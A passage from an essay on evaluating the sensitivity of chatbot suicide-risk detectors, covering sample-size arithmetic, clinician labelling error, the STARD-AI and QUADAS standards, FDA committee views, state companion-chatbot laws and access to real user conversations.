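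7. Repeat the test after each release, because a new model or a reworded instruction can change both error rates.

### How many users does it take?

The number of true cases needed to estimate a sensitivity is roughly

cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To estimate a sensitivity near 95% with a margin of 5 percentage points, a study needs 73 cases (3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05²). At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%, it would have to sample about 49,000 users at random to find that many. In an app like Ash, where about 1% of conversations show a risk, it would need about 7,300 conversations.

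These are minimums. The formula is an approximation, and if the detector caught 69 of 73 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 87% to 98%. A random sample of 49,000 would also contain fewer than 73 cases about half the time. More ambitious aims need larger samples:

| Aim | True cases | Users at a base rate of 0.15% | Conversations at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity near 95% to within about 5 points | 73 | 49,000 | 7,300 |
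| Show that a detector measured at 95% is really above 90% | 140 | 93,000 | 14,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90% between two versions | 430 per version | 287,000 per version | 43,000 per version |

With so few cases among so many users, one rater per user is not enough. Suppose a clinician recognises 90% of cases and 99% of non-cases. Among 49,000 users, that clinician would correctly label about 66 as at risk and wrongly label about 489 others. A perfect detector would not flag those 489, so its sensitivity would appear to be 12%. If a user counted as a case only when two clinicians independently labelled them at risk, about 59 correct labels and five wrong ones would remain, and the detector's apparent sensitivity would be 92%. In practice, clinicians tend to misjudge the same messages, so the improvement would be smaller.

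At five minutes per user, two clinicians would need a combined 8,200 hours or so, which is roughly four years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot of work for a university department, but not for a company with 900 million weekly users.

Sampling near the threshold can't replace most of this reading. Suppose a million users include 1,500 at risk. The detector flags 9,500 users, 1,425 of them correctly. Of the 75 at-risk users it misses, 60 are among the 20,000 users who score just below the threshold and 15 are among the 970,500 who score lower. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged users, 5,000 near the threshold and 10,000 of the lower scorers. They will probably find no cases among the lower scorers and estimate the sensitivity at about 96%. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about 291 cases among all the lower scorers, which would reduce the sensitivity to 80%. To bring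 that limit down to 75 cases, the reviewers would have to read nearly 39,000 lower scorers.

If the target is the user's present state, interviewers would probably find more cases than readers do, but the detector would miss a larger share of them. If 2% of users were suicidal and the detector caught half, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 cases, or some 19,000 interviews. Researchers could reduce the number of interviews by giving everyone a short questionnaire, then interviewing all who screen positive and a random share of the others. Interviewing users is the only design here that could count someone like Beth as a missed case.

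### What existing standards ask for

Most of the protocol comes from standards medical researchers already use. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the STARD reporting standards to AI with 18 new or modified items. More than 240 people were involved in developing it.

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, who labelled the data, which cutoffs the researchers fixed in advance and whether the raters knew the test's results. It also covers how severe the cases were, what other conditions the non-cases had, and whether the data match the people who will use the test. With these details, a reader could spot most of the spectrum problems in published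 chatbot studies.

A reporting checklist doesn't make a study good. Researchers who test a detector on messages written by a language model can comply with the checklist by reporting that they did. They can also leave items blank, as one team did with the items on sample size, algorithmic bias, study registration and access to data.

Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS, to judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. The University of Bristol recommends the latest version, QUADAS-3, for tests used in diagnosis, screening or staging. Reviewers first describe an ideal study of their question, then judge each accuracy estimate against that ideal in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. With earlier versions, they rated whole studies. Rating each estimate separately suits the Ash audit, because the results from its blinded random sample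 deserve more trust than its figure of three failures in 800 flagged conversations.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of a laboratory stain for a mutation in bowel cancer, shows how strict the tool can be. The review rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias because of how researchers had chosen the participants. Other common faults were setting thresholds after seeing the results, checking only some results against the reference test, and excluding unclear results. Published studies of risk detectors have the same faults.

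Both standards fit best when a test gives each person one result at one time. Under STARD-AI, researchers report how much time passed between the test and the reference standard, but a detector that reads every message has no single test date. Researchers have to choose a date, such as that of the first flag, and a different one for people who were never flagged. Neither standard was designed for a test that also talks to the patient and so influences the evidence it will assess next.

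Language models can also give different answers to the same conversation. STARD-AI has items on the software version and any analyses of variability in accuracy, but none specifically on repeated runs. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 at-risk users in one run. Five runs would catch nearly everyone at least once if each user has an 80% chance of being caught in each run, but would still miss 20 people if the detector always misses the same ones. Researchers should therefore run each case several times and report the average sensitivity of a single run, unless the product itself runs the detector several times.

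### Testing again after each update

Companies update their chatbots so often that nobody is likely to read hundreds of thousands of users' messages after each update to check whether sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 90%.

A company could instead keep a bank of real conversations labelled by clinicians and run every new version of the detector on it. Comparing two versions on the same cases takes fewer cases than testing each on a separate set. If only the old version caught 6% of the cases and only the new version caught another 1%, about 220 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop in sensitivity. The developers must not train on the bank, and someone has to add new conversations as people's language changes.

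Stored conversations work well for testing a separate classifier but less well for testing the chatbot itself, because the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies. A reasonable compromise would be to run the stored conversations before every release, review a modest random sample of live conversations soon after the release, and repeat the full study about once a year or after a major change.

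The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss medical devices for mental health that use generative AI, and experts disagreed about how to handle updates. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, said it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted companies to analyse drift in a model's behaviour before approval rather than after. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth, thought developers should test continuously and the FDA should audit how they do it.

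The FDA has a framework for managing future updates to an algorithm, called a predetermined change control plan. For a risk detector, such a plan could state the lowest acceptable sensitivity and list the changes that require a new test.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. Members wanted trials to exclude as few patients as possible and to report false-negative rates for safety events. The summary adds that participants should reflect patients in real-world settings, and that monitoring after approval should mirror the evidence gathered before it. This advice is close to the protocol above, but it concerns medical devices, and the chair said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. By then the FDA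 had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none was a generative AI device for mental health.

A chatbot can also stay outside device review as a wellness product. Thomas Hull of Slingshot told the committee that products like Ash can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that the categories overlap because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. In the Ash audit, about one conversation in 100 showed a risk of suicide or self-harm, which supports her point.

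### What the law requires

State laws reach further than the FDA does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.

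The law also requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable and highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. The evidence for the Columbia scale comes from interviewers who ask people questions, so it doesn't show that software can sort chat messages into the scale's categories. A company whose classifier uses those categories might still argue that it is evidence-based. A more useful reading of the law would require measured error rates for the detector.

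From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report missed cases or false alarms. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, and each refers 9,425 users once:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk who receive a referral | 1,425 | 300 |
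| Other users who receive a referral | 8,000 | 9,125 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 9,425 | 9,425 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 20% |

The companies' reports would contain the same number of referrals. Hanson worries that missed cases will make these reports inaccurate, but even an accurate count of referrals would not show which company has the better detector.

An earlier version of the bill had stricter requirements, which included annual counts of detected suicidal thoughts and regular audits by an independent third party, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 text. A coalition of technology trade groups objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding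 the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The audits would have checked compliance with the bill, so they might not have measured missed cases either.

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies references to clinical practice only in Oregon's and Hawaii's laws. Oregon requires "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding what to do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods. California's law also requires evidence-based methods, which the paper overlooks, and Hanson reports that Connecticut's law uses wording like Oregon's.

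California added a second law in September 2026, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents have sued OpenAI. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that from July 2027, operators must document a child-safety risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They must state which research and benchmarks they relied on. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the assessment as annual, but Brinsa says the final text ties it to releases. GovBuddy also reports that operators must undergo an independent audit, whose reports stay confidential. Tying assessments to releases makes sense because models change, but a company could probably still rely on simulated users and never count missed cases among real ones.

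As introduced in Congress in 2025, the GUARD Act combined disclosure rules with a ban on AI companions for minors. Neither measure would show how well a detector works.

### What companies have published

Anthropic has published a protocol of about three pages with a section headed "Evidence-based Methods". Anthropic says there that its approach draws on in-house experts, outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and observed use, and that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. The protocol gives no sensitivity, specificity or false-alarm rate. SB 243 does not require these figures, but outsiders can't tell from the protocol how many people the classifier misses.

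The protocol also shows why referral counts will be hard to compare between companies. Anthropic displays its banner to people writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help someone else. If it counts those banners as referrals and another company shows banners only to users who seem at risk, Anthropic will report more referrals even if both have the same number of suicidal users.

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the policies of six AI developers as of February 2026. Most directed users to crisis resources, but they were less consistent in documenting how they detect risk and evaluate success. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no policy on self-harm in its terms of use.

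### Access to real conversations

A sound study is hard to run mainly because people must read some of the most private things users write. Even software that infers a user's mental state creates sensitive data, and Hanson points out that laws in Washington and Connecticut protect such inferences as health data. Removing names and other identifiers helps, but it can remove context that raters need, and a distinctive story may still identify its author.

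Asking for consent is fairer to users but can bias the results. Suppose half of the at-risk users write openly about suicide and half are guarded, and the detector catches 95% of the open ones and 40% of the guarded ones. Its true sensitivity is 67.5%. If 20% of the open users agree to take part but only 5% of the guarded ones do, the study will measure a sensitivity of 84%. Researchers can partly check for this bias by comparing participants' detector scores with the distribution of scores among all users, which the company can calculate without anyone reading a conversation. This check will miss guarded users whose scores are similar to everyone else's.

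Reviewers also need to know what to do when they find someone in danger. Reviewers in a study of 49,000 users would find about 73 people at risk, including perhaps four whom the detector had missed. Clinicians have a duty of care and follow legal rules about when to break confidentiality. Whether AI systems should have a similar duty is an open question for Saltz and Leibowicz, who quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

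The Therabot trial offers one solution. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that his team monitored every message in near real time, stepped in when needed and never used the conversations to train the model. Because people reviewed every message, not only those the crisis classifier flagged, a trial like this can also measure the classifier's sensitivity. To preserve blinding, raters could record their judgements before passing urgent cases to a separate clinical team. Participants should know about this arrangement before they agree to take part. Researchers can't withhold help to protect their data, even though intervening would spoil a study of later suicide attempts.

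Using old conversations without identifiers protects privacy better, but a reviewer who finds someone in danger has no way to reach them.

Companies also control who sees the data. At the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, which OpenAI hosted, participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for AI companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. They suggested that a trusted third party could store sensitive conversations and give researchers access to them. Two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to require interfaces that let outsiders test models. Such interfaces would help outsiders run tests with simulated users, but would not give them a random sample of real users.

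Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, propose that users donate their transcripts and agree to have them linked to health records, including records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Researchers would keep identifiers separate and work in a secure environment. They note that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Linked records would identify some of these people, but only those whose crisis led to contact with a health service.

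A company could start with less. Slingshot has shown that sampling users who opt in is feasible, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already given Transluce anonymised patterns from their users' chats. An outside evaluator could write the protocol, choose the random sample and train the raters. The raters would then work inside the company's systems. Only the counts in the two-by-two tables would need to leave the company, with small subgroups merged so that nobody could identify a user from them.
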